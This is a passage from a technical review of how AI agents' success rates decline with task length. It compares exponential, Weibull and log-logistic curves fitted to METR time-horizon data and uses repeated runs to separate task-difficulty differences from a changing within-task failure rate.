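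Repeated runs can tell these two agents apart. If failures are accidents, an agent with a 50% success rate on a task will succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. If failures come from missing skills, the agent succeeds at the same half of the tasks on every attempt, so a second attempt doesn't help. METR ran each model around eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all the runs had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, against about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. Random slips at the same rate in every task of a given length would produce more disagreement, so success in METR's data depends in good part on features of the task that stay the same from run to run.

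The combined success curve across tasks can be exponential even if the failure rate rises during every task. Zhao proves this for a standard survival model in which some tasks are inherently easier than others of the same length. These differences in difficulty make the combined curve fall more slowly at long lengths, which can exactly offset the rising failure rate within each task.

A good exponential fit supports the claim that, across the collection of tasks, the number of things that can make the agent fail grows roughly in proportion to human working time. That is enough to forecast success on similar tasks of other lengths. Choosing a remedy, such as more attempts, better error checking or further training, requires evidence about individual runs.

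### Other tasks measured in human time

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential model on mathematics. Project Euler is a website that publishes problems with a single numerical answer, which people usually reach by finding a mathematical shortcut and then writing a program. The data covered 50 recent problems and 3,840 attempts by 26 combinations of model and settings. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times, counted from when the site published the problem.

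For each of the 22 combinations with enough data, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six groups and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate, forcing it through 100% at time zero. If the hazard is constant, the success rates should follow such a line. The fit was good for most combinations, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit). The half-lives ranged from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4. When the line was not forced through 100%, it still started between 85% and 115% for 18 of the 22 combinations, which is mild further support for a constant hazard.

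Several things weaken this evidence. With only six points, many smoothly falling curves would lie close to a line through them. GPT-5.4's estimated half-life ranged from 3.76 to 5.01 hours depending on the number of groups. Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm. If a model's success rate fell to zero faster than an exponential, this would remove the points that showed it.

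The ratio that Ord used, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon, gives a different result on the same data. Holmes and Schmitt also fitted METR's log-logistic curve and listed both horizons for 19 combinations, for which the median ratio is about 0.49. An exponential has a ratio of 0.32, but the log-logistic curve that best matches it around the half-life has a ratio of 0.37, so the choice of curve accounts for part of the gap. A high ratio means that success holds up well on the shorter problems and then drops quickly, as it would if the hazard rose with length. METR's ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet departs from the exponential in the opposite direction.

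The shape of the curve also depends on which people's times are used to measure task length. For GPT-5.4, the ratio is 0.31 with the fastest solver's time and 0.16 with the average time of the fastest fifty.

Holmes and Schmitt note that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one good idea, after which little work remains that could go wrong. The exponential came close to fitting even though these tasks hardly contain a chain of steps. This is a practical reason not to infer such a chain from the curve.

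Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found that success falls faster than a constant failure rate implies, a gloomier conclusion than Ord's. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided them equally among four ranges of estimated human completion time, and ran ten open-weight models three times on each task. The third column of the table below gives the models' average success rates. The last two columns give what a constant failure rate would imply, calculated for each model from its success rate on short tasks and then averaged.

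| Tasks | Human time | Average success | Constant hazard per human minute | Constant hazard if medium and long tasks are 2 and 4 times as long as short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | starting point | starting point |
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | at most 76% | 62% |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | at most 36% | 46% |
| Very long | 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | at most 9% | no multiple given |

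The assumptions behind the fourth column favor the constant hazard, since every short task is treated as five minutes long and every other task as being at the bottom of its range. Even under these assumptions, all ten models did better on long and very long tasks than a constant hazard allows. Measured in human time, success fell much more slowly than an exponential, and the average didn't fall at all between long and very long tasks.

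Khanal and colleagues based their claim on two comparisons, using the length multiples in the last column. Qwen3 30B solved 22.2% of long tasks, where a constant failure rate predicts 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo solved 12.1% of medium tasks, against a predicted 28.6%. Both shortfalls hold if the multiples are right, but they aren't typical. With the same multiples, eight of the ten models beat the prediction on long tasks, including Mistral Nemo, which solved 12.1% against a predicted 8.2%. The averages therefore don't support faster-than-geometric decay.

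A likely reason for the flattening is that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how long some tasks are for an agent. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, the models' average in software fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so one hazard rate per human minute can't describe both.

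Khanal and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that success falls faster because errors tend to occur together, but linked errors usually help in tasks that require every step to succeed. For example, two parts in series are more likely to both work if they always fail together than if each fails independently at the same rate. Khanal and colleagues are right that linked errors make the number of errors vary more between runs, but if the average number stays the same, this is usually because errors bunch in some runs, which leaves more runs with none.

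### Tasks with a known number of steps

Researchers can avoid the problems with human time by building tasks whose number of steps they control. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, over 10,664 runs. In three of the four kinds of task, the model had to track account balances, follow a variable through a series of reassignments, or apply a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it had to use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, each of which revealed only the next.

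Mittal compared three shapes for how success falls as the number of steps grows: a geometric curve (the pⁿ of the multiplicative model), a straight line and a sudden drop. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. This is better evidence for the multiplicative model than a fit in human minutes, because the steps are real and all necessary. But neither alternative was a smooth curve with a gradually changing failure rate, so the result doesn't show that the rate was constant.

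Success rates fell sharply in some cases on the chain-following task, the one most like an agent's work. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links and 87% of the time with 8. At a constant failure rate, it would then have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. A half-life fitted to the results up to 8 links would therefore have greatly overestimated its success with 16.

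Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But the hazard is the chance of failing given no failure so far, and these averages include steps taken after an error. Mittal found that the models rarely recovered from an error, so the share of correct steps would fall along a run even if the hazard were constant.

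*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for current models. In one test, a model gets a reference image of a mechanical system with 4 to 13 stages. For example, a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over dominoes and tip a seesaw. The model has to write a program for Blender, a 3D graphics tool, that builds a working copy. Another model scores each stage, including its handover to the next, from 0 to 10, and the system's score is the average over its stages.

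The models scored worse on longer systems. Scores declined gradually for GPT-6 Astra, called directly, and for Claude Fable 5.1, working inside the coding agent Claude Code. With 13 stages, both scored about one-fifth as high as on short systems. Without the coding agent, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around 5 stages.

These numbers are not success rates, so fitting a half-life to them directly would be a mistake. But they can still test the multiplicative model. Suppose that a model gets each stage right with probability p and that the first broken stage stops everything after it. The average share of working stages in a system of n stages is then

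(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

This falls much more slowly than pⁿ, because the stages before the break still count. Going from 4 stages to 13 can't bring it below 4/13, or 31%, of its starting value, however small p is. A fall to one-fifth is larger than that, which suggests that each stage was harder to get right in a longer system, though the comparison is rough because the scores are marks out of ten from a judge. The added difficulty would make sense here, because the model has to arrange all the stages in one space, and every extra ramp leaves less room for the others.

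The decline also depended on whether the model was called directly or run inside a coding agent. When GPT-6 Astra ran inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, its average score on these systems rose from 2.47 to 5.25, and the score stayed comparatively steady as the number of stages grew. A half-life measured by calling the model directly would have been a poor guide to its performance inside Codex.

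## Curves in which the failure rate changes with task length

The exponential curve has one adjustable number, the half-life, so it can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes as tasks get longer. Two other curves from survival analysis add a second number that describes how the rate changes.

The Weibull curve is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s is the task length at which success has fallen to 37%, and κ is the shape parameter. The hazard rate at length t is

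(κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1).

When κ is 1, the hazard is the same at every length and the curve is an exponential. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for machine parts that wear out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls. At κ = 0.6, for example, each doubling of task length lowers it by 24%. The horizon at success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ),

which is the exponential's formula with an added exponent.

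METR's log-logistic curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

Its hazard rate is (β/t) × (1 − S(t)), and its horizon is

T_p = T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The hazard falls as tasks get longer if β is 1 or less, but rises at first and then falls if β is above 1. On tasks far beyond the agent's horizon, S(t) is close to zero and the hazard is about β/t, so doubling the length roughly halves the hazard.

The slope given in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies an average β of about 0.87 for agents on METR's original tasks. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The slope was similar for strong and weak models on these tasks, but much steeper on a set of competitive programming problems.

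κ and β are on different scales. A Weibull curve and a log-logistic curve with the same 50% horizon are equally steep there when κ is about 0.72 × β. An agent with a β of 0.87 should therefore have a κ of about 0.63, and κ stays below 1 until β reaches about 1.39. This matters when β is between 1 and 1.39, because the same results then give a hazard that always falls on the Weibull curve and one that rises first on the log-logistic. By Zhao's estimates, GPT-5 had a β of 1.11 on METR's original tasks and 0.79 on the enlarged collection, so the choice of tasks can also change the answer.

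### Hamilton's fits

Hamilton (2026) fitted both curves to METR's results in a January blog post. The post was inspired by Peto's paradox, the observation that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because they suppress errors better. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models also become "tougher" the longer they work.

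He fitted both curves to each AI model separately and compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on fit. He also fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates the parameters of all the AI models together. In February, he repeated the analysis on METR's new data and found no real change.

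κ was below 1 for every model and for the human attempts. For leading models it was between about 0.6 and 0.9, and for humans about 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no clear relationship with capability. Hamilton was cautious about this last result, because the two parameters are hard to estimate separately and some early models failed almost everything.

He took the low κ values to mean that agents "get better over time" and that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. The data can't establish this, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks and the analysis doesn't follow any single run from start to finish.

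The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. The hierarchical analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic.

### Ord's change of view

These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He pointed out that a better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and can never fit worse.

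That evidence is weaker than it sounds because all the models attempted largely the same tasks, so a peculiarity of the tasks would push every κ in the same direction. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which lowers κ for any model whose horizon is nearby. Still, the exponential looks too steep for METR's data. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard makes them only about three times shorter.

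Ord also explained why a low κ is neither good nor bad in itself. Two agents with the same 50% horizon have the same total risk up to that length, but the one with the lower κ has more of that risk on the shortest tasks. It therefore does worse than the other agent on tasks below the horizon and better on tasks above it. With a 50% horizon of 10 hours, lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 raises success on 20-hour tasks from 25% to 35% but lowers it on one-hour tasks from 93% to 84%.

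Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human value, because METR had estimated a very long 50% horizon for it but an unremarkable 80% horizon, which is the pattern a low κ produces. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a κ similar to that of other agents and a scale similar to that of humans. This puzzled Ord, whose only explanation was noise in the data for a single model.

An error in METR's fitting procedure may explain part of the puzzle. Until March 2026, the procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon, widening the gap that Ord had noticed.

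### The human curve

The human results differ more from a constant hazard than Ord first calculated. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, 12 hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for six hours. The actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%, which agrees with the 22% predicted by a Weibull curve with Hamilton's κ of 0.37.

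Ord objects that METR pooled people of different skill, and this pooling could account for the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.6. Suppose half of the people have a constant hazard with a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have one with a half-life of 27 minutes. Together they succeed on 50% of tasks at 1.5 hours and 22% at 12 hours, with nearly all the successes at 12 hours coming from the first group. Pooling people can't explain the AI models' κ values, because each model has its own curve. But since it could explain the gap, the gap is poor evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

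The human Weibull curve also looks wrong for very short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a κ of 0.37, it predicts that people would fail about 5% of five-second tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, cites research on human reliability that puts the failure rate on trivial tasks at 0.5% to 1%.

Comparisons with the human curve also depend on how hard people tried. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures an agent's horizon by where its fitted curve crosses the human one. A commenter wrote that METR's human testers did not have very strong incentives. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be 35.9 minutes.

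### Disagreement at high success rates

The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that many users need. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The log-logistic uses METR's average steepness, and the Weibull uses a typical κ from Hamilton's fits.

| | Exponential | Log-logistic (β = 0.87) | Weibull (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 2 h 2 min | 1 h 31 min |
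| 99% horizon | 8.7 min | 3 min | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 52 seconds | 13 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on 80-hour tasks | 0.4% | 14% | 9% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are within a few percentage points of each other for tasks of one to 20 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of six because the chance of failure falls at different speeds as tasks get shorter. Cutting the length of a short task to a tenth divides the chance of failure by about 10 on the exponential curve, 7 on the log-logistic and 4 on the Weibull.

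The size of the gap depends on the fitted parameters. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic one. The estimate of β can matter as much as the type of curve. Zhao estimates β at about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the log-logistic 99% horizon in the table 18 seconds, shorter than the Weibull's.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Uncertainty is the safer conclusion, because a plausible mechanism is a weak reason to choose between curves that fit equally well, particularly when they disagree mainly about tasks that hardly appear in the data.

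More easy tasks would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate increases. On three-minute tasks, the log-logistic curve in the table gives a 1% failure rate and the Weibull gives 2.9%. Those rates imply about 3 and 9 failures in 300 independent tasks, so a few hundred tasks could begin to separate these two curves. A real test would need more, because researchers would also have to estimate β and κ. Hamilton estimates that failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would produce one failure on average.

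METR's collection has 228 tasks of all lengths. Running the same tasks more often helps much less than adding new ones, because repeated runs of a task usually have the same result. Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If 2% of the easy tasks had broken instructions or scoring, they would cause enough failures to match the difference between the two curves. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing 99% horizons on its results page. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. Hamilton adds that short tasks may be different in kind from long ones, in which case a curve fitted to one would be little help in predicting the other.

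Very long tasks could also separate the curves, but using them would be very expensive. Distinguishing a 14% success rate from a 9% one takes roughly 300 tasks, and each 80-hour task would represent two weeks of human work. METR's collection has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### How much the curve changes METR's horizons

The choice of curve has smaller effects on 50% and 80% horizons. *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, a March 2026 note by Barry for METR, measures these effects. Most of its examples use Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, about 12 hours. Few tasks are longer than that, so the model's curve depended heavily on the modelling assumptions.

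METR's log-logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent achieves 90%, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable under the model. The flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To show this, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

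Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's method, including the Weibull curve and a log-logistic curve multiplied by 0.995, which gives the agent at least a 0.5% chance of failure on any task. With that minimum, a 99.9% horizon doesn't exist. Other alternatives used no fixed formula, such as a rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

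He then tested how well each method predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve with the same β for every model did best, though the Weibull and most of the other log-logistic versions did about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared β did better than METR's separate slopes, on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. Much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is therefore probably noise, which is another reason not to conclude much from the shape of the curve for Opus 4.5 alone.

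Other choices Barry examined had effects of similar size:

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are public | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Often larger changes, mostly lower for recent models |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Smaller |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with 0–60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with 0–50% possible |

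Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

Barry first estimated the size of the errors in task lengths. He found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. To correct for these errors, he used a method called SIMEX, which adds more random error to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to its value with no error.

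The correction brought the curves closer together. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 became 7 hours 38 minutes with METR's log-logistic curve, 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull, and 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared β. Barry warned against relying on these figures, because adding a similar amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

He considers the sample of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. About 230 tasks span lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the success rate at a given length depends on which kinds of task are common at that length. This alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Adding long tasks narrows the range. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated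 horizon to 2.3 times.

More elaborate models don't settle the question, even for the 80% horizon. Moss (2026) used a Bayesian model in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

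Thomas Kwa of METR and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to hard and easy tasks together, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to treat METR's figure as a horizon for tasks of average difficulty. Barry had built a Bayesian model that also averaged over easy and hard tasks, and it gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because Moss had included tasks with only estimated human times when measuring how much difficulty varies. Errors in those estimates would make tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do.

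## Why differences between tasks can look like a falling failure rate

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. These differences can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one.

Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. Its per-step accuracy is 0.999 on the easy kind and 0.95 on the hard kind, and neither figure changes from the first step to the last. Someone who doesn't know that there are two kinds sees only the average:

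| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Apparent hazard per step since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 0.006 |
| 500 | 61% | almost 0% | 30% | 0.001 |

The apparent hazard falls by a factor of more than 20, although no task's hazard changes, because the mix of tasks that the agent still gets right shifts toward easy ones. Hard tasks make up 38% of its successes at 10 steps and less than 1% at 100 steps. Beyond that length, the average curve follows the easy tasks.

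Demographers see the same problem in death rates. People who are frail for their age tend to die sooner, so a group of ninety-year-olds consists largely of robust people, and the group's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one member's risk. In a 1979 paper, James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard called the hidden multiplier on each person's hazard *frailty*. For agents, frailty is a property of the task and covers everything that makes it harder or easier than others of the same length. In the example, the hard tasks have about 51 times the frailty of the easy ones.

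Economists have the same problem interpreting unemployment data. People who have been out of work for a year are less likely to find a job next month than people who lost theirs last week. This may be because long unemployment damages people's prospects, or because the most employable people have already found jobs.

Constant hazards that differ from task to task could also produce the low κ values in Hamilton's fits, which Ord took as evidence of a falling hazard.

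### What one run per task leaves open

Zhao works out how far this ambiguity goes. If a log-logistic curve has a steepness β of 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces it exactly, and the same is true of a Weibull curve with a κ of 1 or less. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Give each task a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary across tasks with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/T₅₀. The pooled success rate at length t is then

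∫ e^(−λt) × T₅₀ e^(−λT₅₀) dλ = T₅₀ / (T₅₀ + t) = 1 / (1 + t/T₅₀),

with the integral running over all positive λ. This is METR's curve with β = 1. No such mixture exists when β is above 1, because the log-logistic hazard then rises at first, and the hazard of a mixture of constant rates never rises.

A more general result lets the hazard change during a task. Each task gets a hidden multiplier Z, and the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

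e^(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here k is the shape within a task. The multiplier is the same on every run of a task, and its distribution doesn't depend on task length. Zhao proves that this model can produce a log-logistic curve of steepness β if and only if k is at least β. For a pooled Weibull curve of shape κ, k must be at least κ. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only flatten the pooled curve, so the curve sets a minimum for k but no maximum.

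A κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6. The failure rate within each task could be falling (k = 0.7), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 3). More tasks wouldn't help, because even perfect knowledge of the pooled curve wouldn't distinguish these cases. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the hazards widely between tasks, and got a fitted κ of 0.53, which is lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models.

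The minimum is informative when β is above 1, because k must also be above 1. Zhao estimated β to be above 1 for 15 of 32 models on METR's original tasks, but for only one of 20 on the enlarged collection.

### What a second run adds

Running the agent twice on each task can distinguish differences between tasks from a falling failure rate, at least within this model. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent completes 46% of 100-step tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, two runs would both succeed 0.46² = 21% of the time. But both runs succeed on 82% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Evaluators call the probability that two runs both succeed pass^2, and the probability that four runs all succeed pass^4.

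The agent's single-run success rate on 200-step tasks is also 41%. With a constant hazard, two runs of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one run of 200 steps, whether the task is easy or hard. So pass^2 at any length equals the single-run success rate at twice that length.

If the hazard rises during a task, the total risk doubles before the length does. In Zhao's model, total risk grows in proportion to t^k, so it doubles when the length is multiplied by 2^(1/k). This gives

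pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t),

where S is the single-run curve. On a chart where each unit along the horizontal axis is a doubling of task length, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve moved left by 1/k units. The distance between the curves therefore reveals k.

The next table shows three agents with the same single-run curve, a log-logistic with β = 0.8. Only the second run tells them apart.

| Hazard within each task | k | Single-run success at the 50% horizon | pass^2 at the 50% horizon | Ratio of lengths at equal success |
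|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 2.4 |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 2 |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% | 1.4 |

The differences in pass^2 are only a few percentage points, so measuring k takes a lot of tasks.

The direction of the change doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that if the average hazard up to each point never rises as a task goes on, the ratio in the last column is at least 2 at every length. A ratio reliably below 2 is therefore evidence that risk builds up faster later in the task, but a ratio above 2 doesn't prove that it builds up more slowly.

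In the extreme case, an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. pass^2 then equals the single-run rate, so the ratio is 1 and k is infinite. An agent that never slips but lacks certain skills would do this. A high k could therefore come from either an agent that gets worse as it works or one that meets an obstacle it can never pass somewhere in each task.

### METR's repeated runs

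Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs, 41,629 on the original 170 tasks and 24,008 on the enlarged collection of 228. The two sets share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they aren't independent samples. Zhao counts a model as leading if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes. Five models met that standard on the original tasks and ten on the enlarged collection.

Every estimate of k for a leading model was above 1. On the enlarged collection, the estimates ranged from 1.3 for Claude 4 Opus to 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5's was 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.8. The table shows how many leading models had their whole interval above 1, for several choices of data.

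| Data used | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, with every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

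None of these analyses gave any model an interval entirely below 1. METR's runs therefore contain no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, though Zhao points out that failing to detect a decline doesn't rule one out.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the first row suggests, because it disappears on the enlarged collection when the analysis uses only measured task times or only estimated ones. This is partly because dropping either group leaves fewer tasks and so reduces precision. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts supplied the times for 29% of the tasks. But the estimates of k also fell. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse on the enlarged collection, the median k was 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with only measured times and 1.0 with only estimated times.

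The figure for all tasks is higher than the figure for either group, which suggests that mixing the groups creates part of the apparent rise. The comparison is rough because only 13 of the 20 models had enough tasks with estimated times. Mixing could have this effect because most of the longest tasks have estimated times, so the proportion of each group changes with task length. Zhao lists mixing and errors in the times as possible explanations but couldn't confirm either.

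### The assumptions behind the estimate

The method needs several assumptions about METR's data, and Zhao couldn't verify any of them:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate of k |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of a task are independent, given the task's difficulty | Runs launched together share a server fault | Usually too high |
| Hidden difficulty has the same distribution at every length | Long tasks are harder minute for minute | Too high |
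| Decisions to repeat, discard or select runs didn't depend on the results | Evaluators repeat hard, long tasks more often | Uncertain, but too low in Zhao's examples |
| The mix of task types doesn't distort the curves | Long tasks come from different sources than short ones | Either direction |
| Human times are accurate | The people timed were unusually fast or slow | Too low if the errors are random |
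| The pooled curve is log-logistic | The true curve has another shape | Unknown |

The exact value of k also depends on the Weibull formula. As a check, Zhao estimated k a second time from how often three runs all succeed. On the enlarged collection, the two estimates differed significantly for five of the 20 models, including one of the ten leading models.

Zhao could test only the independence assumption, by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Across all models, runs from the same batch showed no clear sign of extra agreement. But the test is weak. In simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time. A leading model's k would fall to 1 on the enlarged collection only if the leftover correlation were much larger, between 0.26 and 0.65 depending on the model.

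Errors in human times are less of a threat to the finding, because random errors make a rising hazard harder to detect. When Zhao corrected for these errors using Barry's estimate of their size, the median k for leading models on the enlarged collection rose from 1.9 to 2.3.

Even a correct k describes the hazard within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one (the prefix assumption). Without that assumption, k still describes how success changes with length between tasks of equal hidden difficulty. If k is 2 and an agent completes one task 90% of the time, it would complete a task twice as long 66% of the time, compared with 81% under a constant hazard. The pooled curve would therefore make someone too optimistic about giving an agent a longer version of a job it already does well.

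These results remove the main reason to believe that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but they give much weaker support to the idea that agents become more likely to fail.

### Other analyses of hidden difficulty

An anonymous paper under review for the ICLR 2027 conference, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, reaches a similar conclusion from the same data. According to Zhao, it estimates the distribution of hidden difficulty from repeated runs without assuming a formula for that distribution, and it also finds corrected shapes above 1. This is a useful check on the method, but it adds no new runs. The estimator's results may also be too high, as they were in Zhao's tests on artificial data, where its intervals missed the true value in two of four trials.

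The anonymous paper also notes a limit on its conclusions. If difficulty grows as a power of task length, the exponent of that growth adds to k, and results recorded only at the end of tasks show only the sum. For example, a constant hazard (k = 1) on tasks whose difficulty grows with the square root of their length would look like a k of 1.5. The title is therefore safer to read as a criticism of the earlier interpretation than as a finding about what happens during a run.

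In an October 2026 preprint, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría used the same runs to study reliability, comparing the usual 50% horizon with the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average, the 50% horizon was about 2.3 times as long as this second length on the original tasks and 2.4 times as long on the enlarged collection. With constant hazards, it would be four times as long. Zhao calculates that the observed ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6.

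Moss's Bayesian model from February 2026 estimates how much hidden difficulty varies between tasks. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. This spread is why his 80% horizons for average tasks and for randomly picked tasks differed so much, although some of the spread may come from errors in the task lengths, as Barry suspected.

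Pranay Mahendrakar argued in an October 2026 preprint that three accounts of agent failure (a constant hazard, steps that become less reliable, and a log-logistic curve) may be compatible because they describe different levels of the same data. In the example at the start of this section, each task has a constant hazard, but the collection as a whole doesn't. Zhao reports that Mahendrakar recommends publishing the distribution of success rates on individual tasks over repeated attempts, and building realistic tasks in versions of controlled length.

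### How often runs agree

These results come from the agreement between runs that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data, where 83% of run sets were unanimous. Independent runs would be expected to produce 60%, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. The other 23 percentage points come from tasks whose outcome looks uncertain from their length but is nearly fixed for that AI.

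In the example with two kinds of task, eight runs (METR's usual number) on a 100-step task would all succeed or all fail 70% of the time. If every task had the same 46% success rate, this would happen 1% of the time.

Some of a task's hidden difficulty depends on which AI attempts it. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task a difficulty shared by all the AIs, but they also had to allow for extra correlation between one AI's runs on the same task. Two AIs of equal overall ability can therefore reliably solve different tasks, and a model that gives each task a single frailty, the same for every AI, would be too simple.

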